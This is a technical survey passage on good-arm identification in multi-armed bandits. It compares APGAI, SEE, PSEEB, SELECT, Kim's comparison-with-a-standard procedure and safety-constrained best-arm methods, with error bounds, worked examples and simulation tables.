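All the rules so far need an error level at some point. Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, propose a sampling rule that uses neither an error level nor a sample budget. Their algorithm, APGAI, pulls the arm with the largest value of

√nₐ · (μ̂ₐ − μ0).

This rule uses the APT-G formula but keeps the sign and selects the largest value instead of the smallest. If every average is below the baseline, both rules select the arm with the weakest evidence that it is bad. Once some average is above the baseline, APGAI pulls the arm with the strongest evidence that it is good.

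The user may ask for an answer at any time. APGAI answers None if no average is above the baseline, and otherwise names the arm with the largest value. This suits a trial that may lose its funding early or receive an extension. Jourdan and Réda prove that, after any fixed number of samples t, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

K e√2 · log(e²t) · √x · exp(−x), where x = (t − K − 2m) / (2αH).

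Here m is the number of good arms and H is the sum of 1/Δₐ² over all arms. The constant α is 2 if any arm is good and 9 otherwise. In the running example, H is infinite because Δₐ is 0 for arm 3. Without arm 3, H is 44.1, and the bound falls below 5 percent after about 1,610 samples.

The bound shows how quickly errors become rare, but the user can't calculate it because H depends on the unknown gaps. It can also be weaker than the bound for sampling all arms equally. With a good arm present, Jourdan and Réda's bound for equal sampling shrinks roughly as exp(−t/(4K/Δ²)), where Δ is the best arm's gap. For the same four arms, 4K/Δ² is 64, while the corresponding number for APGAI is 4H = 176, so APGAI's bound shrinks more slowly. In their experiments, however, APGAI did at least as well as equal sampling. One experiment used data on 18 protocols for giving stem cells to infants with brain damage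 from premature birth, and with budgets of up to 200 samples, the adaptive rules found an effective protocol more reliably than equal sampling.

To limit the error probability in advance, the user adds a stopping rule. APGAI recommends an arm once √nₐ · (μ̂ₐ − μ0) reaches a threshold that depends on K, δ and t. This is an LCB test whose radius is the threshold divided by √nₐ. With five arms and δ = 0.05, arm 1 of the running example typically passes this test after about 86 pulls.

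When there is no good arm, the expected number of samples APGAI needs with this stopping rule reaches the theoretical minimum as δ goes to zero. When there are good arms, the proven bound grows with the sum of 2/Δₐ² over all of them, so adding good arms makes the guarantee worse. Jourdan and Réda attribute this to the algorithm's greediness, since it does not look for the arm that is easiest to certify. They found that it occasionally ran for very long when the good arms had different means, and report that forcing some exploration solves this.

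Greediness helped in another of their experiments, which used 100 arms with means of either 0.5 or −0.5, a baseline of 0, and the same stopping rule for every algorithm. APGAI's stopping time did not change with the number of good arms, while HDoC, LUCB-G and Murphy Sampling took longer to stop as that number rose. Those three keep exploring all the good arms, while APGAI settles on one.

### Murphy Sampling and Sticky Track-and-Stop

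Murphy Sampling, which Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier introduced in 2018, is based on Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a plausible set of means given the data so far and pulls the arm that is best in that draw. Murphy Sampling uses only draws in which at least one arm beats the baseline. (The original problem looks for arms with low means, so this condition describes the worst case, which explains the name.) The algorithm only decides whether a good arm exists, but Li and Cheung adapt it to return one by adding APGAI's stopping rule.

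As Jourdan and Réda explain, the share of pulls that Murphy Sampling gives to each arm converges to the ideal share. Its stopping time divided by log(1/δ) therefore converges to the theoretical minimum with probability 1. But nobody has proved an upper limit on its expected number of samples, and a few extremely long runs could make that number large. It can also be slow to compute, so Li and Cheung left it out of their simulations where no arm was good. It is probably slow in those cases because draws with a good arm become very rare once the data show that every arm is bad.

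Track-and-Stop, an algorithm for finding the best arm, uses the current averages to estimate the ideal share of pulls for each arm, then pulls arms to match those shares. If several answers are correct, the estimated shares can keep changing as the averages favor one answer and then another. Degenne and Koolen's Sticky Track-and-Stop (2019) avoids this by ranking the possible answers in a fixed order and working toward the first one still consistent with the data.

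Sticky Track-and-Stop reaches the theoretical minimum number of samples as δ goes to zero, whether or not a good arm exists. Jourdan and Réda found that its speed at ordinary error levels depends heavily on where the good arms fall in the chosen order. Li and Cheung (2026) discuss a later bound by Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli that holds at every error level. One of its terms is 10K⁴, where K is the number of arms, which comes to 16 billion for 200 arms. The bound is then too large to be useful, although the algorithm may need far fewer samples.

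### A run that never ends

In Li and Cheung's two-arm counterexample, arm 1 has Gaussian rewards with a mean above the baseline, and arm 2 always pays exactly the baseline. The fraction of runs that never end depends on the algorithm.

HDoC and lil'HDoC discard arm 1 only if its first samples are so bad that its UCB falls below the baseline. They can neither recommend nor discard arm 2, because its LCB is always below the baseline and its UCB always above it.

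This happens rarely, since for δ = 0.05 and Kano and colleagues' radius, the chance that arm 1's UCB ever falls below the baseline is at most about 1 percent. HDoC can therefore still be δ-correct, but its expected number of samples is infinite.

APGAI has a much more serious problem here because it can abandon an arm without strong evidence. As soon as arm 1's average falls below the baseline, its value in the APGAI formula is negative while arm 2's is 0, so APGAI pulls arm 2 forever. If arm 1's mean is 0.5 above the baseline, its first reward is below the baseline 31 percent of the time. Later rewards can also bring its average below the baseline, and overall about 47 percent of runs never end.

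This is consistent with Jourdan and Réda's theorem, which assumes that no arm is exactly at the baseline. Their definition of δ-correctness also counts only wrong answers as errors, not runs that never stop. The definition used here requires the procedure to stop, so APGAI is not δ-correct in this example.

Arms rarely give exactly the same reward every time. If arm 2's rewards vary, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that its value will eventually fall below arm 1's and APGAI will return to arm 1, though this can take an extremely long time.

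### SEE: search loosely, then certify strictly

Li and Cheung's 2025 algorithm, Sequential-Exploration-Exploitation (SEE), separates finding a good arm from certifying it. It works in phases k = 1, 2, 3, ... and keeps separate sets of samples for exploration and certification.

1. In phase k, SEE explores at the loose error level δₖ = 1/3ᵏ. It pulls the arm with the highest UCB, as LUCB-G does, but with the radius based on doubling blocks. It nominates an arm when that arm's LCB is above the baseline, with a constant C just over 1 widening the radius in this LCB.
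2. If every UCB is at or below the baseline, the exploration result is None. SEE returns None as its final answer only if δₖ is below δ/3, and otherwise moves on to the next phase.
3. If exploration nominates an arm, SEE pulls only that arm and applies the LCB test to its certification samples. The radius uses the strict error level δ/(K·5ᵏ). If the arm passes, SEE recommends it and stops.
4. Both activities have limits. Exploration ends without a result if the total number of exploration samples exceeds 1000(C + 1)²K·2ᵏ·log(4K/δₖ). Certification fails if the nominated arm has more than 1000·2ᵏ·log(4K·5ᵏ/δ) certification samples. In either case, SEE goes to the next phase, with a stricter exploration level and higher limits.

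Exploration and certification samples both carry over from phase to phase, but exploration samples never count toward certification. An arm nominated because of lucky early samples must therefore pass certification on fresh samples.

For δ = 0.05, the exploration levels in the first four phases are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and 1/81, and SEE can't return None before phase 4. It can recommend an arm in phase 1, because a nomination at the 1/3 level only determines which arm SEE attempts to certify.

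The limits prevent the endless run in the two-arm example. If arm 1 starts badly, exploration may pull arm 2 until it reaches the limit. However, SEE never discards arm 1. In the next phase, δₖ is smaller, so the confidence radius is wider. After enough phases, arm 1's UCB is above the baseline again, while arm 2's UCB gets closer to the baseline with every pull. SEE then returns to arm 1.

When there is a good arm, SEE can wrongly answer None only if the best arm's UCB falls below the baseline in a phase where δₖ < δ/3. The radii in those phases are at least as wide as the radius for δ/3, so if the UCB fails in any of them, the UCB for δ/3 fails too. The probability of wrongly answering None is therefore at most (π²/6)(δ/3), however many phases SEE runs.

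The same reasoning works for certification, where the radius is narrowest in phase 1. If a bad arm passes in any phase, it also passes with the phase 1 radius, and the probability of this is at most (π²/6)(δ/5). Adding the two bounds gives the 0.88δ mentioned earlier. Li and Cheung also prove that SEE stops with probability 1.

The expected number of samples, if there is an arm above the baseline, is at most

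γ · [ log(1/δ)/Δ₁² + log(K/Δ₁²) · Σₐ 2/max{Δₐ², (μ₁ − μₐ)²} ],

where μ₁ is the highest mean and γ depends only on C. The strict error level δ appears only in the term for the best arm. Because of the maximum in the denominator, an arm at the baseline no longer makes the bound infinite. In the running example, arm 3 contributes 2/0.5² = 8 to the sum. If every arm is below the baseline, the bound is γH₋(log(1/δ) + log H₋), where H₋ is the sum of 2/Δₐ² over all arms.

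To compare SEE with the two earlier rules in the running example, we again set all averages equal to the true means. Exploration in phase 1 then takes 121 samples, and certifying arm 1 takes 106 at δ = 0.05 or 243 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| LUCB-G | 234 | 551 |
| HDoC | 204 | 399 |
| SEE | 227 | 364 |

At δ = 0.05, SEE needs more samples than HDoC, because keeping separate sets of samples adds more than the loose exploration level saves. At the stricter δ, SEE needs fewer, partly because its radius is narrower than Kano and colleagues'.

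These figures assume that the first nomination is correct. If SEE nominated arm 3 in phase 1, it would usually pull that arm about 15,200 times before giving up. Li and Cheung chose the factor of 1000 in the limits to simplify the proof, and say that any other positive constant would give the same main result. A lower factor is worth considering for small problems.

### PSEEB: random subsets of arms

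SEE's bound is within logarithmic factors of the minimum if only one arm is above the baseline. The bound is looser if many are, because SEE still explores all K arms instead of a random subset. In their 2026 paper, Li and Cheung address this with PSEEB (Parallel Sequential Exploration Exploitation on Brackets).

PSEEB shuffles the arms once and forms nested subsets from the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, ending with all K. It runs a modified copy of SEE on each subset, and the copies take turns pulling one arm each. They share no samples, and each gets an equal part of δ. PSEEB returns the answer from the first copy to finish.

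Only the copy with all the arms may answer None. If a smaller subset contains no good arm, its copy has to keep sampling even after the data make this clear, because there may be good arms outside the subset.

With 1,000 arms there are 11 copies. If half the arms are good, the subset of four arms contains at least one good arm about 94 percent of the time. A random subset of s of the K arms misses all of the j best arms with probability at most exp(−js/K). PSEEB can run without being given the right subset size, because the whole run takes at most 11 times as many samples as any one copy takes to finish.

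When some arm is above the baseline, Li and Cheung's bound on the expected number of samples is of order

log K · min over j ≤ m of [ log(1/δ)/Δⱼ² + log³K · (log(4K) + log₂(1/Δⱼ²)) · H(j) ],

where m is the number of arms above the baseline and H(j) is the cost of finding one of the j best arms, as defined in the previous section. If no arm is good, the bound is of order log K · H₋ · log(H₋/δ). PSEEB therefore comes within logarithmic factors of the minimum on every problem the model allows.

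For 1,000 arms with gaps of 0.5, those logarithmic factors multiply H(j) by about 23,000, before the unknown constant is included. The multiplier may be smaller in actual runs, since proofs of this kind often give loose bounds, but the main text of the paper reports no simulations. With only a few arms, running several copies will probably use more samples than it saves. The running example would need four copies, the largest of which would explore all five arms just as SEE does.

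### How the rules compare in simulations

Li and Cheung tested SEE on six families of problems with a baseline of 0.5, using 10 to 200 arms and an error level of 0.001 or 0.0001. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs. They compared SEE with HDoC, LUCB-G, lil'HDoC, and adapted versions of Track-and-Stop and Murphy Sampling. They left out Sticky Track-and-Stop because it depends on the order of the answers, and APT-G because it had already performed poorly.

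| Means of the arms | Up to 50 arms | 200 arms |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.25 | SEE fastest | SEE fastest, with a larger lead |
| One at 0.65, the rest at 0.5 | adapted rules faster than SEE | adapted rules faster than SEE |
| A quarter at 0.65, the rest at 0.5 | adapted rules faster than SEE | SEE faster |
| Half at 0.65, the rest at 0.5 | adapted rules faster than SEE | SEE faster |
| All 0.65 | adapted rules faster than SEE | SEE faster |
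| Evenly spaced from 0.35 to 0.65 | adapted rules faster than SEE | the adapted rules' lead has narrowed |

"Adapted rules" means the adapted Track-and-Stop and Murphy Sampling, except in the first row, where Murphy Sampling did not run. SEE beat HDoC, LUCB-G and lil'HDoC on almost every problem. The exceptions had 10 or 20 arms, only one of which was above the baseline. SEE's lead was larger at the stricter error level, as expected from the theory.

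As the share of good arms grew, SEE needed fewer samples and the adapted rules needed more. Adapted Track-and-Stop would therefore probably do better with a few dozen arms, even though it has no proven limit on its expected number of samples. SEE has the advantage when there are hundreds of arms and many of them are good.

Every answer in these runs was correct. At an error level of 0.001, at most one mistake is expected per 1,000 runs, so this result mainly confirms that the tests are cautious. If HDoC and LUCB-G used their original, wider radius, the comparison with them doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling rule.

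The authors tested APGAI separately because its results were so different. They counted a run as a failure if it had not stopped after 50,000 samples per arm. The table gives the number of failures in 1,000 runs at δ = 0.001.

| Means of the arms | 10 arms | 30 arms | 50 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced from 0.35 to 0.65 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A quarter at 0.65, the rest at 0.5 | 152 | 22 | 6 |
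| One at 0.65, the rest at 0.5 | 373 | 462 | 549 |

When every arm was bad, APGAI stopped sooner than all the other algorithms, including SEE. It did worst when only one arm was above the baseline and the rest were exactly at it, as in the counterexample. With ten arms of this kind, the runs that did stop took about 24,000 samples on average, so a run of 500,000 was about 20 times as long.

The good results in Jourdan and Réda's 100-arm experiment came from problems where every arm was 0.5 from the baseline. An organization that expects most new options to make no difference faces a situation closer to Li and Cheung's problems, and should not use APGAI without forced exploration.

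### SELECT: testing an arm while using it

All these algorithms stop sampling once they recommend an arm. Many organizations keep collecting data after they switch, because every customer who uses the new option provides another result. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, study this situation. They measure the total shortfall below the threshold over T uses,

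Σₜ max{μ0 − μ_Aₜ, 0},

where Aₜ is the option in use at time t. A use of an arm above the threshold adds nothing, and its extra reward can't make up for earlier losses. This is stricter than the running-total condition for conservative bandits, under which a surplus can pay for experiments.

Testing at a fixed error level and then switching permanently does poorly on this measure. If the test picks an arm 0.2 below the threshold with probability 0.05, the expected shortfall is 0.01 per use, or 10,000 over a million uses. The total keeps growing because nobody checks the arm again.

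Feng and colleagues' algorithm, SELECT, keeps checking. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and works in rounds. With a finite number of arms, round i has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary reward-maximizing bandit algorithm for 4ⁱ uses, then choose one of those uses at random and take its arm as the candidate.
2. Use the candidate 4ⁱ times without testing it.
3. Keep using the candidate as long as its LCB, with radius √(4 log n / n), is at or above the threshold. Here n is the number of rewards from the candidate in this round. When the LCB falls below the threshold, start the next round.

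In this algorithm, an arm must keep passing the LCB test to stay in use. The radius is wide at first, so without the long second step even a very good arm would fail at once. After 4⁵ = 1,024 uses the radius is 0.16, so an arm 0.2 above the threshold will typically pass from round 5 onward. The first two steps take 2,728 uses in total over rounds 1 to 5. In the third step, a bad candidate gets only about one extra use on average.

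If some arm is above the threshold by Δ, the expected total shortfall is at most of order K/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, however long the organization continues. Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on K/Δ by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If no arm reaches the threshold, SELECT's loss compared with the best arm grows roughly as √(KT), as it does for the ordinary algorithm SELECT uses in its first step. The bound on the shortfall does not depend on how close the bad arms are to the threshold, so the method also works for continuous choices such as prices. In a pricing simulation based on avocado sales, SELECT had a smaller shortfall than every alternative tested.

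A limit on the expected shortfall doesn't rule out a very large one. Feng and colleagues prove that, for some problems with two arms, SELECT's shortfall exceeds T/14 with probability at least

¼ exp(−2 (log T)²).

For T = 1,000 this is only about 10⁻⁴², so the result describes how fast the probability shrinks and does not by itself show a practical danger. A variant called SELECT-LITE makes large shortfalls rarer by lengthening the rounds more slowly and using wider confidence bounds. Its expected shortfall also stays below a fixed limit and was similar to SELECT's in simulations.

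SELECT has no δ, never gives a final recommendation, and never returns None. It will also use bad arms while searching, so the organization must be able to tolerate the resulting losses. If each switch is expensive or hard to reverse, a limit on the probability of a harmful switch is more useful than a limit on total shortfall.

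## Finding the best arm among those that beat the baseline

An algorithm that stops at the first certified arm may return arm 2 of the running example. That arm improves on the baseline by 0.3, but arm 1 improves on it by 0.5. If a firm will use the new option for years, the extra 0.2 may justify a longer test. Researchers have studied four targets, and the correct answers depend on which one the decision-maker chooses.

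| Target | Correct answers in the running example |
|---|---|
| Any arm above the baseline | arm 1, 2 or 3 |
| All arms above the baseline | the list 1, 2, 3 |
| The best arm, if it is above the baseline | arm 1 |
| An arm within ε = 0.25 of the best and above the baseline | arm 1 or 2 |

If every arm is below the baseline, the correct answer is None for all four targets. Arm 3 appears in the first two rows because an arm whose mean equals the baseline counts as good here. Conventions vary. Li and Cheung require a good arm's mean to be at least the threshold in their 2025 paper, but to exceed it in their 2026 paper.

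*Differential Good Arm Identification* (2023) studies how to find all the good arms. The agent reports good arms as it finds them and stops when it has labeled every arm good or bad. In the running example, it would almost always run forever because of arm 3. An agent looking for the best arm avoids this problem because it only has to establish that arm 3 is worse than arm 1. It has difficulty when the top arms are nearly tied, but allowing a tolerance of ε removes that difficulty.

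### Comparison with a standard

Statisticians studied how to find the best arm among those that beat a baseline long before bandit researchers did. They called the problem "comparison with a standard", and it belongs to the field of ranking and selection. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace that field to Paulson, who asked in 1949 which of several treatments is best once a test has shown that they differ. By 1952 Paulson was also comparing new options with a standard. This problem has K + 1 possible decisions: keep the standard, or declare one of the K new options the best and better than the standard. The early methods were not sequential, but in 1962 Paulson published a sequential procedure that could drop weak options before the end.

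Bechhofer and Turnbull's *A (k+1)-Decision Two-Stage Selection Procedure for Comparing k Normal Means*, from the 1970s, gives a version for noise of unknown size. In its example, a buyer can choose one of three lots of bolts or none, and a lot is acceptable only if its mean strength is at least 60,000 psi. If no lot's mean strength is above 60,000 psi, the buyer wants at least a 95 percent chance of buying nothing. If the strongest lot's mean is at least 250 psi above both 60,000 psi and the second-strongest lot's mean, the buyer wants at least a 90 percent chance of choosing the strongest lot.

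The buyer first tests 16 bolts from each lot and estimates a standard deviation of 753 psi. The buyer then uses this estimate and a table of constants to set a total sample of 112 bolts per lot and a margin of 156 psi. After testing the other 96 bolts per lot, the buyer takes the lot with the highest average if that average is above 60,156 psi, and otherwise buys nothing. The margin is about 2.2 standard errors of a 112-bolt average, so this is an LCB test with a single look. If the two strongest lots are nearly tied and both are at least 250 psi stronger than the third, the 90 percent probability applies to choosing either of them.

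Nelson and Goldsman's 2001 paper, *Comparisons with a Standard in Simulation Experiments*, extended two-stage procedures to computer simulations of competing systems, whose outputs may differ in variance. It also covers the common practice of feeding the same random inputs to every system. The shared randomness cancels when two simulated systems are compared, but not when one of them is compared with a fixed number. Nelson and Goldsman warn that this practice can be counterproductive in comparisons with a standard.

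### Protecting the standard

Kim (2003), in *Comparison with a Standard via Fully Sequential Procedures*, replaced the two stages with a check after every round of samples. Write d for the smallest difference worth detecting, which the literature calls the indifference zone. Kim's procedure guarantees that

- if no arm is above μ0, it keeps the standard with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if the best arm is at least d above both μ0 and the second-best arm, it chooses the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ.

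If the best new option only ties with the standard, the procedure therefore returns the standard. An ordinary best-arm procedure could just as well return the new option.

Hong and colleagues explain that a lead of at least d is required because no procedure can be reliable on both sides of an exact tie. The same difficulty arises when the best arm is exactly at the baseline.

But it also leaves some cases without a guarantee. If the best arm is above the standard by less than d, neither of Kim's statements applies, so they don't even limit the chance of choosing an arm below the standard. The LCB test's safety guarantee has no such exception. Hong and colleagues also report counterexamples in which a procedure of this kind does not reliably pick an arm within d of the best when several arms are that close. However, a procedure that always finds an arm within d of the best with the required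 probability will also find the best arm with that probability when that arm leads by more than d.

For a known standard, Kim's procedure in its simplest form works as follows.

1. Choose δ, d and a first-stage sample size n₀. Raise the standard to μ0 + d/2. An arm no better than μ0 is then at least d/2 below the raised standard, and an arm worth detecting is at least d/2 above it.
2. Take n₀ samples from each arm and estimate S², the variance of the difference between each pair of options. For an arm and the standard, this is just the arm's own variance. Set each pair's starting margin to η(n₀ − 1)S²/d′, where d′ is d for two arms and d/2 for an arm and the standard.
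3. After r samples from each remaining arm, compare the totals, counting r(μ0 + d/2) for the standard. Remove any option whose total is behind another's by more than the current margin, which is the starting margin minus rd′/2, or zero once that becomes negative.
4. Stop when only one option remains. Otherwise take one more sample from each remaining arm and repeat step 3.

The constant η comes from the formula

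η = ½[(2β)^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1], with β = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K).

The procedure always ends because the margin shrinks to zero, and after the first stage the experimenter can calculate the latest round in which it could end. In the running example with d = 0.2 and n₀ = 10, every starting margin is about 62 if the variance estimates are accurate. If the totals also follow the true means, arm 5 drops out after 57 rounds, arm 4 after 78, arm 3 after 104, the standard after 138 and arm 2 after 207. The procedure then uses about 650 samples in total. With d = 0.1, removing arm 2 would take about 495 rounds.

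Kim compared the procedure with Nelson and Goldsman's two-stage method in 1,000 simulated experiments per setting, with n₀ = 10, d ≈ 0.32 and δ = 0.05. The table gives the average number of observations when one arm was better than the known baseline and the worse arms had noisier outputs.

| Means | Arms | Two-stage | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, d apart | 5 | 1,918 | 419 |
| Evenly spaced, d apart | 100 | 772,964 | 5,726 |
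| All but the best equal to the standard | 5 | 1,932 | 673 |
| All but the best equal to the standard | 100 | 774,855 | 187,093 |

The two-stage method sets its sample sizes from the variances alone, so it takes almost as many observations when most arms are far behind the best one as when they are close. Kim's procedure drops arms early when they are far behind, but its advantage over the two-stage method is much smaller when all the inferior arms are close to the best one.

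Shivam, Chattopadhyay and Hazra (2026), in *Extreme Population Selection under Multistage Sampling design With Applications*, say clinical trials are a main motivation for this line of work. They note that Kim and Nelson later removed the assumption of normally distributed data. The procedures of Shivam et al. use stratified and clustered samples to select the best or worst of several populations by measures other than the mean, such as income inequality.

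### The baseline as an extra arm

Adding an arm 0 whose reward is always μ0 lets an existing best-arm algorithm reach the same target. If the algorithm returns arm 0, the answer is None. The algorithm doesn't need to sample arm 0, since its mean is known.

A simple measure of the cost adds up 2/gap² over all the options that have to lose, with each gap measured from the best arm. In the running example, arms 2 to 5 and the baseline give

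50 + 8 + 4.1 + 2 + 8 ≈ 72.

Certifying only that arm 1 beats the baseline takes 8 samples on this scale. Most of the extra samples needed to find the best arm are due to arm 2, whose mean is only 0.2 below arm 1's. If arm 2's mean were 0.45 instead of 0.3, its term would be 800. Lowering the baseline to −0.5 would only reduce the baseline's term from 8 to 2. Any other arm above the baseline is closer to the best arm than the baseline is, so ruling it out always takes more samples than ruling out the baseline.

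On the same scale, allowing ε = 0.25 reduces the sampling required from 72 to about 25, because it adds 0.25 to the gap between arm 1 and each rival. Classifying every arm would require 88 without arm 3 and an infinite amount with it.

The total of 72 is still too low because it treats arm 1's mean as known when comparing it with the other arms. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) gives the exact minimum for small δ in ordinary best-arm problems, along with the best share of samples for each arm. In the running example, the corresponding total is 215, with about 93 percent of the samples going to arms 1 and 2. The baseline doesn't affect this total, since the samples that separate arm 1 from arm 2 are more than enough to show that arm 1 beats the baseline. At δ = 0.05, finding the best arm takes at least 570 samples on average, compared with 21 for certifying arm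 1. Kim's procedure comes close to 570 in the calculation above, but there d happened to equal the gap between the two best arms.

### Certifying both claims

A decision-maker who wants proof that an arm is the best and that it beats the baseline can stop and recommend arm a once

LCBₐ > μ0 and LCBₐ > UCB_b for every other arm b.

The algorithm answers None once every UCB is below μ0. If all the confidence bounds hold, both claims about the recommended arm are true. With Kano and colleagues' radius, the probability of any wrong answer is at most 0.82δ, and the probability of recommending an arm below the baseline is at most 0.41δ, as before.

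In the running example, arm 1 typically meets the baseline condition after 126 pulls. Separating it from arm 2 requires a radius below 0.1 for both arms, which takes about 4,570 pulls each. The whole test takes about 9,500 samples. With the normal-mixture radius, arms 1 and 2 would need about 1,280 pulls each.

Using a separate bound for each arm adds to the number of samples needed, because it allows for the worst possible error in both averages at once. Errors in two independent averages partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their difference is only √2 times that of one average, not twice. Bounding the difference directly would need roughly half as many samples for small δ. Kim's procedure benefits from this because it compares the totals directly.

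If two arms are exactly tied for best, the rule above will almost never stop. A weaker alternative is to recommend the arm with the highest LCB among those that have passed the LCB test. After 500 pulls each, arms 1 and 2 typically have LCBs of 0.23 and 0.03, so both pass and arm 1 is the choice. Arm 2's UCB is still 0.57, above arm 1's LCB, so the bounds don't prove that arm 1 is better, although arm 1 has the higher average in 99.9 percent of such samples.

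The bounds do limit how much the decision-maker can lose by stopping here. If they hold, arm 1 beats the baseline by at least 0.23 and is at most 0.57 − 0.23 = 0.34 worse than the best arm. To meet the ε target, the decision-maker can stop once the highest UCB among the other arms is at most ε above the chosen arm's LCB. With ε = 0.25, that takes about 760 pulls of each of arms 1 and 2 instead of 4,570.

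Choosing the arm with the highest LCB favors arms with many samples, and multiplying every confidence radius by a number above 1 would strengthen that preference. A promising arm with few pulls may therefore lose to a slightly worse, heavily sampled one. The decision-maker can adopt the first certified arm and keep testing the others. All the bounds hold simultaneously at every sample size, so the probability that any arm adopted along the way is below the baseline is still at most δ.

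### When safety is a separate quantity

So far, whether an arm is acceptable and how good it is have both depended on the same number. In medicine the two are often separate, since a drug's effectiveness is a poor guide to its side effects. The goal is then to find the arm with the highest reward among those within a safety limit.

In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022), each pull gives a noisy reward and a noisy measurement for each safety limit. The paper's algorithm, BESIDE, rules out an arm by showing either that it exceeds a limit or that some safe arm has a higher reward, whichever is easier. Suppose arm A is the best safe arm and is 0.5 inside the limit. Arm B's reward is only 0.05 lower than A's, but it exceeds the limit by 0.5, so it is easier to rule out on safety. Arm C exceeds the limit by just 0.05, but its reward is 0.5 lower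 than A's, so it is easier to rule out on reward.

BESIDE needs to show that A is safe, that B is unsafe and that C is worse than A. Each of these has a gap of 0.5, so the number of samples needed is proportional to 3/0.5² = 12. An algorithm that first determined whether every arm was safe would have to resolve C's safety gap of 0.05, which alone contributes 1/0.05² = 400. An algorithm that first ranked all the arms by reward would need as many samples to rank B.

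Camilleri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BESIDE returns an arm whose reward is within ε of the best safe arm's. But that arm may exceed each safety limit by up to ε. Tightening the limits by ε in advance prevents this but may exclude the best safe arm. The guarantee covers only the returned arm, so BESIDE may sample unsafe arms during the search.

The model is linear: each arm is a list of p known features, and its reward and safety values are weighted sums of those features. In the worst case, BESIDE needs on the order of p/ε² samples, times a logarithmic factor that depends on the number of arms and safety limits. Up to logarithmic factors, this is no worse than finding the best arm without safety limits. In one simulation, every arm was safe, but the arm with the highest reward was hard to prove safe. With 100 arms, BESIDE needed about half as many samples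 as a method that first determined which arms were safe.

### Separate tests for safety and performance

In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) let the decision-maker choose an arm and test either its performance or one of N safety requirements. Such separate tests are often possible in drug development, where a laboratory can measure a drug's potency without measuring its toxicity. An arm is feasible if it meets all N requirements, so the decision-maker can rule it out by showing that it fails one, but needs evidence on all of them to declare it feasible.

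They define a cost H as the sum of 1/gap² over the claims that need proof. An arm that performs better than the best feasible arm must fail a requirement, so its gap is its largest violation. An arm that performs worse contributes the cheaper of the two ways to rule it out, or its performance gap if it is feasible. The best feasible arm contributes a term for every requirement, plus one for its lead over the next feasible arm, if there is one. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, any δ-correct procedure needs an expected number of tests of at least

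2H log(1/(2.4δ)).

Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm returns an arm only when its bounds show that the arm meets all the requirements and performs better than every other arm still in contention. If it rules out every arm as infeasible, it reports that no feasible arm exists. They prove that the algorithm is δ-correct and that, as δ goes to zero, its expected number of tests is within constant and logarithmic factors of the minimum.

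One of their test problems uses results from an arthritis trial. It requires an adverse-event rate below 50 percent and an infection rate below 25 percent.

| Dose | Effective | Adverse events | Infections | Cheapest proof | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 36% | 58% | 16% | less effective | 91 |
| 25 mg | 34% | 51.9% | 25.9% | less effective | 64 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 61.2% | 18.4% | too many adverse events | 80 |
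| 150 mg | 46.5% | 46.5% | 20.9% | meets both requirements | 1,411 |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 61% | 29.3% | too many adverse events | 83 |

The correct answer is 150 mg, the only feasible dose. About 82 percent of H comes from proving that it meets the two requirements, which it does by only 3.5 and 4.1 percentage points. In the running example, most of H came from a close rival instead. An algorithm that compared effectiveness first would waste many samples separating 150 mg from 75 mg, whose rates differ by 0.4 points. Cai and Kandasamy left that method out of their plot because it performed so poorly.

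They also ran simulations with five arms and three requirements. The next table gives the number of samples other methods needed relative to the paper's method, averaged over ten runs.

| Arms to rule out | Feasibility first | Performance first | Test everything together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perform better but are infeasible | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 |
| All are feasible but perform worse | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
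| A mixture | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 |

Someone who knows which kind of problem they have can do better with a simpler method. When every rival is infeasible, testing feasibility first takes 42 percent fewer samples than Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm, but on the other problems it takes three or four times as many.

### Fixed budgets

With a fixed number of samples T, the aim is to make a wrong answer as unlikely as possible. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, study a linear model in which each pull reveals a reward and a cost, and the best arm must have a cost below a known limit. The error probability shrinks roughly as exp(−ΓT), and the most likely of four mistakes determines Γ:

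- choosing an arm that has a higher reward but exceeds the limit;
- choosing an arm within the limit that has a lower reward;
- choosing an arm that has a lower reward and exceeds the limit;
- rejecting the best arm because it seems to exceed the limit.

An arm that is worse in both respects can win only if the data are misleading about both its reward and its cost. If the reward error has probability about exp(−0.01T) and the cost error about exp(−0.02T), both occur together with probability about exp(−0.03T).

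Bian and Tan prove that no sampling rule can achieve a larger Γ than their algorithm in the limit as T grows. Their error probability is the posterior chance of a wrong answer given the data, under a bell-shaped distribution for the unknown weights. A decision-maker can't use the result to determine how often the algorithm errs with, say, 500 samples.

*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) gives a bound for finite budgets. Each arm has several attributes, such as the services of a car repair shop, and each sample measures one of them. An arm is feasible if every attribute's mean is above the threshold. The goal is to find the feasible arm with the highest average over its attributes, or to answer 0 if there is none. The algorithm removes one arm per round. It gives extra samples to attributes near the threshold and reserves part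 of the budget for those that currently look too low, so that a few bad results don't eliminate the best arm.

For 1-sub-Gaussian noise and a large enough budget, they prove that the error probability is at most

3K² exp(−T / (32 H log K)),

where H measures the problem's difficulty. They also show that for some problems no algorithm can get below (1/6) exp(−1200T / (H log K)). The two bounds depend on K, H and T in the same way within the exponent, but their constants differ by a factor of 38,400. For five arms, the upper bound drops below 5 percent only when T is about 377 times H, and the user doesn't know H.

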